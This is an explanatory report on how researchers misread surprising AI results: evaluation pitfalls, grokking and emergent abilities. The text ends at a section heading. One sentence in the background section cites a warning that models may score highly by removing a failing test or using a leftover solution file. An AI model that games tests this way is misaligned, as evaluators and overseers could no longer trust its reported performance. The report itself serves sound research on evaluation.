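# How researchers misread surprising model behaviours before correcting their interpretation

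## Background: how a test result becomes a claim about a model

When an artificial intelligence (AI) model does something unexpected, researchers explain it with the ideas they already hold. A surprising result's first reading is the explanation that accompanies it when it first appears or first becomes widely known. This reading shapes what other researchers study next, and sometimes what companies and governments decide about safety. Later evidence has overturned or narrowed some first readings, in work as different as training small networks to learn arithmetic and testing whether chatbots help people make biological weapons.

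Researchers can record a score accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it, because the conclusion also depends on several assumptions.

### Training, testing and scoring

Developers build a modern AI model by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. They feed it examples, called training data, and keep adjusting the numbers to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A language model predicts text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its loss at each step is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

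Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of questions that the model gets right. Either loss or accuracy can change without the other. Suppose the probability of the right answer to a question rises from 1% to 40%, while a wrong answer stays at 50%. The loss on that question falls from 4.6 to 0.9, but the model's top answer is still the wrong one, so its accuracy on the question stays at zero.

A network can reach a low loss on its training data just by memorising the examples. Researchers therefore set aside test data, which the network never trains on. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the aim of training as generalization, meaning correct predictions on examples outside the training set. A network is overfitting when it fits its training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. The usual sign is a training loss that keeps falling while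 the test loss stalls or rises.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, or metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. A benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if its score is good evidence about the phenomenon. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

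Test scores also depend on chance. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it can affect the order of the training examples or which of several likely answers a model gives. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, so a single question is worth more than 3 points. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

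### From outputs to a claim about risk

An invented example shows where assumptions enter. An evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into computers. She collects 40 short programs, each with one planted security flaw, and asks the model for the number of the faulty line. The model gets one attempt per program and cannot run the code. A script checks each answer against the stored line number. The model gets 10 right, a score of 25%, while last year's model got 5. She reports that the model can find a quarter of software flaws, twice as many as its predecessor, and that it is still too weak to help an attacker.

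Her score already depends on the metric. If the model described the flaw correctly in 8 of the 30 failures but gave the line just above it, a rule that accepted neighbouring lines would put the score at 18 out of 40, or 45%, for the same outputs. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, and 21.1% required particular output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce. Metrics can also be too generous. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may score highly without solving the task, for instance by removing a test that fails or finding a solution file left in the test environment.

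Treating the score as a measure of ability requires further assumptions. One is that the 40 programs resemble the programs she cares about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly on the first measure and not on the second. If her programs were a random sample of some wider population, the standard error of her 25% would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or about 7 points, so the model's accuracy on that population could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Its lead over last year's model is 12.5 points with a standard error of about 9, and chance could easily produce a lead of that size. Her programs are also not a random sample of real software, since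 30-line exercises with one flaw each are very different from a company's code base.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can also raise a score. Suppose 12 of the 40 programs came from a teaching website that prints the solutions, and the model solved 6 of those 12 (50%) but only 4 of the other 28 (14%). That gap would suggest memorisation without proving it, since teaching exercises may be easier.

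Contamination is also hard to rule out by searching for copies. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where a test item appears word for word in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where a reworded version does. A filter that matches strings of words can miss paraphrased or translated items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) traces several routes into the training data: files scraped from a benchmark's public repository, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems, collections of benchmark-like questions used for later training, and deliberate inclusion to climb a leaderboard. Bean and colleagues add a slower process that requires no leaked questions. When many developers compete on one benchmark for years, methods that happen to suit it survive, and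 the field as a whole overfits to it.

The evaluator has also assumed that her setup showed what the model can do. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model access to a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the evaluator let her model run the code and try five times, it might find 24 of the 40 flaws. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in one test setup and its performance in a better one. Here it is 35 points,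 larger than any other correction in the example.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks with token budgets (the amount of text a model may process on a task) well above the usual ones. Scores kept rising past the usual budget on several benchmarks, but the extra tokens added little on others. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a fixed low budget can understate the newest models most and make progress look slower than it is. In *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...*, the technology news site The Decoder reports that one model in the institute's work could complete tasks that would take a human expert about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and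 roughly four hours with 50 million.

Elicitation has no natural stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and it aims for the level of effort a motivated bad actor would make. Any claim about what a model can do is therefore also a claim about how much effort is spent on eliciting it.

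A null result, where a test finds no effect or no ability, is hard to interpret. The ability may be absent, or the test may have been too weak to find it, for example because the budget ran out, a tool was missing or there were too few participants. McFadyen and colleagues note that when a larger budget doesn't help a model, the model may have reached a real limit, or the protocol may have blocked it in some other way. How much a null result should count therefore depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if it existed.

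The last step, from ability to risk, needs a baseline, which is how well people do the task without the model. Misuse risk depends on uplift, the improvement over that baseline when people have the model's help. If a free scanning program already finds 38 of the 40 flaws, even the well-equipped model that finds 24 adds little for an attacker who has the scanner. But if novices find 2 flaws alone and 20 with the model, it adds a great deal. The evaluator measured neither baseline, so her data don't support her sentence about attackers, whichever score she uses. They also don't cover propensity, which is what a system tends to do with an ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the likelihood of harm depends on propensity as well as ability.

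Baselines matter just as much for claims about training methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several small models whose developers had reported better mathematical reasoning after further training. Most of the improvements fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced when only the random seed changed.

Claims also become broader as people repeat them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. In their composite example, a study gives medical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning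 mode and no tools. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions a stronger model would reverse.

### Overstated and understated readings

A reading is overstated if later evidence supports a weaker claim about the model or method, and understated if it supports a stronger one. Most of the assumptions above can fail in either direction. Elicitation, for example, is usually too weak, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts against the same questions can overfit to them and report an ability that will not carry over to new ones.

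Researchers have long called overstated claims about models hype. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that the opposite error, understating what models can do, had become common in research on language and was getting less scrutiny. In one of his examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in 2017. The scores of leading systems dropped sharply, and the best system fell from 81 to 39 out of 100 on one version of the test. The experiment was sound, but papers went on citing its result as a fact about current systems even after a newer model scored 69 on that version by 2019. Bowman also warned about test sets built from questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, and similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability.

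For safety decisions, underestimating a model is the more obvious danger. A company that does so may release the model without sufficient safeguards and learn of an ability only when someone outside finds a better way to elicit it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating the results of dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them. This is sensible where weak elicitation is the main worry, but it does not work as a general rule for reading scores, because contamination or a loophole in the metric can push a score above the model's real ability.

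Overstated readings also do harm by encouraging people to rely on a system where its failures hurt someone, or to trust a training method that does not work. Exaggerating a dangerous capability (one that could enable large-scale harm) can lead to restrictions with no benefit, and it makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Bowman argues that understatement damages researchers' credibility too, because an operator who can see that a system works has little reason to listen to researchers who insist that it doesn't, even when they are right about its harms.

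### What counts as a case

An episode counts as a misreading only if it has a dated first interpretation that someone published or many people repeated at the time, and documented later evidence that changed that interpretation, such as a new metric, a cleaned set of questions, a stronger setup or a better baseline. A newer model's success where an older one failed is not enough on its own, because the older model may have failed for exactly the reason people gave. That success can still show that someone drew too broad a conclusion from the older model's failure.

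This report covers only first interpretations that were later corrected. These cases show how interpretations go wrong and what corrects them, but we can't use them to estimate how often first interpretations are wrong, because the sample leaves out those that held up.

A correction may explain only part of a surprising result and leave the rest standing. It may also need revising later, because the metrics, questions and baselines in its own tests can fail in the same ways as those in the original tests.

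## Grokking: generalization that arrives after training seems finished

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many worked sums a language model needs to see before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorised the sums in the training data but failed on new ones. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* reports that the pair then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that the models could add.

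Burda and Edwards would have missed this if they had stopped training at the usual point. Developers usually end a run once the training loss is close to zero or the loss on held-out examples starts to climb, because further training costs money and normally makes overfitting worse. By then the network has memorised its examples, and Burda and Edwards would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that their models couldn't learn the rule.

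### A million steps of division

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* and studied it on small arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which wraps around to 5. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on half of the table's 9,312 entries, and it had to fill in the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its digits or size.

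Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where each step is one update to the network's weights (the numbers it learns). Accuracy on the held-out half showed little improvement until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, the usual sign of overfitting.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalization can begin. They allowed only 100,000 steps in most of their experiments, which would have ended the division run just as the first signs of generalization appeared. Networks trained on some of the other tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, never generalized within that limit, even when they trained on 95% of the entries. Power and colleagues concluded that those networks had memorised the data without finding any real pattern. That may be right,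 but the same conclusion about division at step 100,000 would have been wrong.

The wait also depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Five such cuts would multiply the wait by five to eight. With more data the delay shrank, and on large training sets the two accuracy curves rose almost together. Grokking therefore appears in a narrow range of training set sizes, where the data are just sufficient to determine the rule and still easy to memorise.

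### Luck or hidden progress

The sudden jump in accuracy looked like luck, and in January 2022 the researcher Beren Millidge suggested that it was. Once a network fits all its training examples, many different settings of its weights fit them equally well. Further training might move the network between these settings at random until it reaches one that also works for new examples. If so, nothing inside the network should improve steadily before the jump.

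In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They then worked out from its weights how it added, and found that it had improved steadily during training.

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. In a smaller case, 3 + 5 modulo 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around the circle, so each step is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Turning by 3 places and then by 5 makes 8 places, a full circle plus one, so the answer is 1. The network gives every candidate answer c a score, or logit, rather than reading off this position directly. The score is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), where P is the modulus and k, the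 frequency, is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
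| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer gets the full score at every frequency, but wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at another. Adding the scores from two frequencies widens the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. This matters more with 113 numbers, where the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 at frequency 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. It stored the sine and cosine of each number's angle and combined them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

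They tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they deleted everything except the five.

Once researchers knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is measured with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the circle method starts to work. Excluded loss is measured on the training examples with those frequencies removed from the output. It stays low while memorised answers are enough and rises once the network depends on the circle method.

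Together the measures divide the run into three phases. During memorization, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network wasn't yet using the circle. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was building the general method alongside its memorised answers. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised part shrank away and the test loss suddenly dropped, so test accuracy jumped after most of the learning had already happened.

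This is strong evidence against a random walk in these networks. A random walk is also less likely because each step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that normally comes from choosing examples. However, researchers can compute the progress measures only if they already know which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't use the measures to predict when the jump will come.

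### Explanations that rely on shrinking weights

In those runs the weights shrank during both circuit formation and cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attributed this to weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint that discourages memorising).

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already proposed that the size of the weights causes the delay. They measured size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They found that networks can fit the training data at any norm above a certain level, but generalize well only in a band around that level, which they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with large weights soon fits the training data, but generalizes well only after weight decay has shrunk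 its norm into the zone. If the norm starts at w₀, the zone lies at w_c and the strength of weight decay is γ, the delay is about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the delay.

The delay did vary in this way in a small test network. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on purpose. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights, and the network generalized long after it had fitted the training images. The delay was less pronounced with film reviews and molecules. On an addition task, keeping the weight norm small nearly removed the delay.

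Their account doesn't explain why the general rule should need smaller weights than a memorized table. Varma, Shah and colleagues offered a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They suppose that the network contains two circuits, or sets of weights that work together, one storing the training answers and one computing the rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, favours large logits, and weight decay favours small weights, so training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit. Storing more examples takes more weight, while the rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. The rule is therefore more efficient above some critical training set size. If the rule circuit also forms more slowly, the network memorizes first and generalizes later.

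From this they predicted that a network which had already grokked would lose the rule if it kept training on too few examples. Test accuracy did fall, from 100% to near zero, once the reduced training set was below a sharp threshold. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They also confirmed that memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general circuit does not. They thought a network near the critical size might settle at partial accuracy, which the theory allowed but did not require, and at least 6 of 200 runs did.

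Predictions like these are stronger evidence for the theory than a good fit to already known curves. But the theory requires weight decay, which Power and colleagues' best-known run did not use. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and accept that it is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting weights, may itself be somewhat biased toward efficient circuits.

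### Grokking while the weights grow

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose throughout training, so shrinking weights can't be the general cause of grokking. Because the run used plain gradient descent, it also counts against a proposal that grokking comes from instabilities in more elaborate training procedures.

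Kumar and colleagues' own explanation is that grokking comes from a late change in the network's features, the internal quantities it computes from its input. Early in training a network can be "lazy", meaning that it fits the examples by reweighting the roughly random features it started with. In that state it behaves like a linear model, and if its initial features suit the task badly, it will fit the training data without generalizing. Later it enters a "rich" phase and changes the features themselves. Grokking happens when the rich phase comes late and the training set is large enough for the network to find the rule but small enough to fit without it.

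They could control laziness directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change. As they lowered the constant, grokking gradually disappeared from Liu and colleagues' MNIST setup, with the initial weights unchanged, and from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, which would explain why Liu and colleagues saw a link between grokking and the weight norm.

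This explanation covers more cases than the weight-norm account, but it doesn't predict the length of the delay. It also didn't settle the debate about weights, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

### Softmax collapse

The experiments also seemed to conflict. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, while Power and colleagues' headline run grokked with no weight decay. The setups differed in several ways, including the share of the table used for training (30% against 50%) and run length (40,000 steps against a million). In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of data strongly affects whether models grok without regularization, because of how computers round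 numbers.

A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum. Computers often store these numbers in float32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision, so adding anything smaller than about 2⁻²³ (one part in 8.4 million) to 1 leaves exactly 1. If the right answer's logit is 16 higher than a rival's, the rival's term in the sum is e⁻¹⁶ times the right answer's. That is just below the threshold, so adding it leaves the sum unchanged. When this is true of every rival, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The example then stops pushing the network to strengthen its right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

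Logits become this large because a network that has fitted all its training examples can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up the logits. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 2 and the only other answer has a logit of 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers it to 0.018 without changing the network's answer. Training keeps lowering the loss this way, usually by scaling up the weights, and makes little progress towards the general rule. With few training examples, the network reaches collapse sooner, sometimes before it has improved on the test data at all.

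Prieto and colleagues tested each part of this explanation. Using 64-bit numbers in the softmax delayed the collapse and allowed more generalization, though this was not enough for the smallest training sets. Using 16-bit numbers made the collapse happen sooner. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had stayed at chance on addition modulo 113 now grokked without regularization, while their weight norm increased substantially. Finally, they removed the part of each training step that only scales the weights. In one experiment, the network then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial overfitting.

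Grokking doesn't require weight decay, but weight decay helps by pulling the weights back along the direction in which training would otherwise inflate them. Nanda and colleagues' null result without regularization is weak evidence that regularization is necessary, since their training set was small enough for collapse to come early. Kumar and colleagues avoided collapse by using mean-squared error, which penalises logits that overshoot their targets, but Prieto and colleagues note that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in that setting.

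Whether modular addition produces grokking also depends on how the numbers are fed into the network. Usually each number has its own input. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random string of 14 binary digits, memorising became harder and the delay disappeared.

### Weight norm, rounding and a proof

Larger weights normally produce larger logits, so earlier experiments had changed both together. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separated the two effects. Truong held the norm fixed during training and found that a norm 15% higher made the network take 3.4 times as long to grok. Keeping the higher norm but dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which returned them to their earlier scale, removed 83% of the extra delay on one addition table and 89% on another. With cross-entropy, then, the norm acts mainly through the logits.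 With mean-squared error, the norm had about half as large an effect, through a mechanism that Truong did not identify.

Truong also checked his results for rounding errors. With the norm held 25% above its baseline, networks using 32-bit numbers grokked at about 25,000 steps, but 31% of their training examples showed softmax collapse. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same networks did not grok within 60,000 steps. Truong treated the 32-bit result as spurious and excluded it from his analysis. At the 15% setting, both number formats gave similar times, so the main finding still holds. Rounding had stopped generalization in Prieto and colleagues' experiments, but here it seems to have produced an apparent case of it. The 64-bit networks might still have grokked after step 60,000, so even this correction depends on the length of the run.

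Most of this evidence comes from experiments on neural networks, but *To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives a proof for ridge regression, a classical form of linear fitting that penalizes large weights. An invented example shows how a delay can arise in such a model. Suppose a model has two weights, and the second input is always zero in the training data. The correct value of the second weight is also zero, but it starts at 10. Fitting the data removes 10% of the first weight's error at each step, so 99% of that error is gone after 44 steps. Only weight decay reduces the second weight. If it removes 0.01% per step, the same 99% reduction takes about 46,000 steps. In the meantime, the model fits its training data but fails on new examples where the second input matters.

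*To Grok Grokking* proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression with more weights than training examples. The model overfits early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and then reaches an arbitrarily small test error. The paper also bounds the delay and shows how to lengthen or remove it by changing the training settings. Since a linear model never changes its features, a move from lazy to rich learning can't be the only cause of grokking. The proof assumes weight decay, so it doesn't explain cases of grokking without it.

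### The dispute over group multiplication

Even when researchers can inspect every weight, they can disagree about what a network has learned. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the circle method to groups, which are sets of operations that can be carried out in succession. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Networks trained on this task also grok.

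Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each candidate answer. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, and rotation around a circle is a special case. Several findings supported this proposal. The network's logits followed the pattern the method predicts, with two representations accounting for 84.8% of their variation. The researchers also found traces of the matrices in the input and output weights, and of the product in the middle layer. Removing the parts the method uses destroyed performance.

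Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. A coset is a class of related reorderings, such as the 24 that move object 1 to place 5. In their account, each neuron adds a contribution from a to a contribution from b, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's class. Enough of these classes together identify the answer without matrix multiplication.

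"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argues that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, counting cosets and multiplying matrices. A network that counts shared cosets also produces logits with the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found. The paper reports finding no matrix multiplication itself, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1.

Stander and colleagues also ran a test on which the two accounts differ. The neurons in these networks output zero whenever their total is negative, so a neuron can output zero even though the two contributions haven't cancelled. If cancellation is the signal, the network should improve when negative totals are treated as positive ones, whereas the matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement. They made that change without retraining, and the average loss across 128 networks fell from about two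 millionths to less than a trillionth.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) revised both accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the representations do matter, but in a way that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. They turned this explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input, which is a stricter test than agreement with observed patterns. The program ran three times faster than checking every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of their networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

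The dispute does not overturn the circle method for modular addition. Stander and colleagues' alternative can't apply there because 113 is prime, so the numbers modulo 113 don't divide into smaller cosets of this kind.

### What is settled and what is not

Grokking is real, and a flat test curve is poor evidence that a network has stopped learning. Grokking requires neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm, and it depends on training conditions that researchers can change. In the addition networks that Nanda and colleagues examined, the general method formed gradually, well before test accuracy rose. This does not settle whether the sudden jumps that appear with larger models also hide gradual change.

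Researchers still don't agree on a single cause of grokking. In 2024 Lauro Langosco, a researcher at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review that he saw no consensus. The accounts have since moved closer together. Large weights lead to lazy training and inflate the network's logits, inflated logits can stall learning, and weight decay counteracts both. Liu and colleagues were right that the weight norm influences the delay, and overstated their case mainly by treating it as the cause. But the mechanism under mean-squared error is unknown, and Varma and colleagues list as open questions why the general circuit forms more slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the amount of data shrinks.

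Nobody has a general way to tell in advance whether a network that has only memorized its data will generalize later. *To Grok Grokking* proves its bounds for linear models, though experiments suggest that they also describe some neural networks. It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which learn many skills at once and at different speeds. In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks never generalized on some tables, and we still don't know whether those networks had reached a limit or the runs were too short.

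## Emergent abilities: sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Grokking is a sudden change within a single training run. Researchers have also reported sudden changes between finished language models of different sizes. On some tests, every small model does no better than guessing, but a larger one does well. If models gain abilities this way, this year's model failing a test is little evidence that next year's will fail it too.

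### Flat curves that turn upward

Researchers describe a model's scale by its number of parameters (weights) or by its training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The loss of language models falls smoothly as scale grows, along curves known as scaling laws. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which accuracy did not improve smoothly. Accuracy stayed near chance up to some scale, then rose well above chance. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

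One of their curves shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that hundreds of researchers contributed. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracies of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

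Another curve shows accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 and two DeepMind families, Gopher and Chinchilla, did no better than guessing at around 10 billion parameters or fewer. Their largest models, with 70 to 280 billion parameters, scored far higher. But these families came in very few sizes. The Gopher curve goes straight from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, a 43-fold increase in training compute, and Chinchilla's last step is a 66-fold increase in compute. Accuracy rose somewhere in those gaps, but the data don't show how abruptly.

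The scale at which an ability emerged also varied between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, while Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better despite being smaller and using less compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

### The warning in the original paper

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that scoring long answers by exact match can make many small improvements look like one sudden jump, an objection that later became famous. They also measured cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that on all six it improved among small models whose accuracy was still near chance.

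They did not think this explained emergence away. Several of their examples were multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. On three such tasks, they compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers and found that the loss had improved for both. Smaller models tended to give more extreme probabilities, and a few values close to zero make an average loss much worse. The probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. On these tasks, a falling loss did not mean that the models were getting steadily better at choosing the right answer.

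The claim spread without these qualifications. In early 2023 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Readers were partly responsible for the misreading, but the paper's wording also contributed, because it went directly from "absent in small models" to "unpredictable". That inference holds only if one extrapolates from the flat accuracy curve alone.

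### GPT-3 and the Word in Context test

Wei and colleagues also described an earlier error in the opposite direction. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw one worked example in its prompt, even at 175 billion parameters. With several examples it reached about 55% on the development questions, but this advantage disappeared on the official test set.

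GPT-3 predicts each token from the tokens before it. Its developers suggested that this design, or its training objective, might have caused the failure. They proposed a bidirectional model of similar size as a remedy, since it can use the words on both sides of a token.

PaLM has the same left-to-right design as GPT-3. Google trained a version with 62 billion parameters, using about as much compute as GPT-3, and one with 540 billion, using about eight times as much. The larger version scored clearly above chance. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so performance improved with scale, without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

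They underestimated what left-to-right models could do, though they offered their explanation only as a possibility. PaLM's success doesn't show that their remedy would have failed, since a bidirectional model might have passed the test at a much smaller size.

### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the warning about metrics into a theory with testable predictions. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting a token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and exact match requires every token to be right, the model's accuracy is about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p).

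The table shows this calculation for a 10-token answer. The loss in each column is roughly 30% of the loss in the previous one. Under the assumed law, each step requires multiplying the model's size by about the same factor, so the columns would be evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic axis.

| Probability that a token is right | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
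| Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability that all 10 are right | under 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would report that the ability was absent in the two smaller models and appeared in the third, even though accuracy on individual tokens had not changed abruptly. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is false, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

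Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with p = 0.5 would answer about one question in 1,000 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task.

### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image networks

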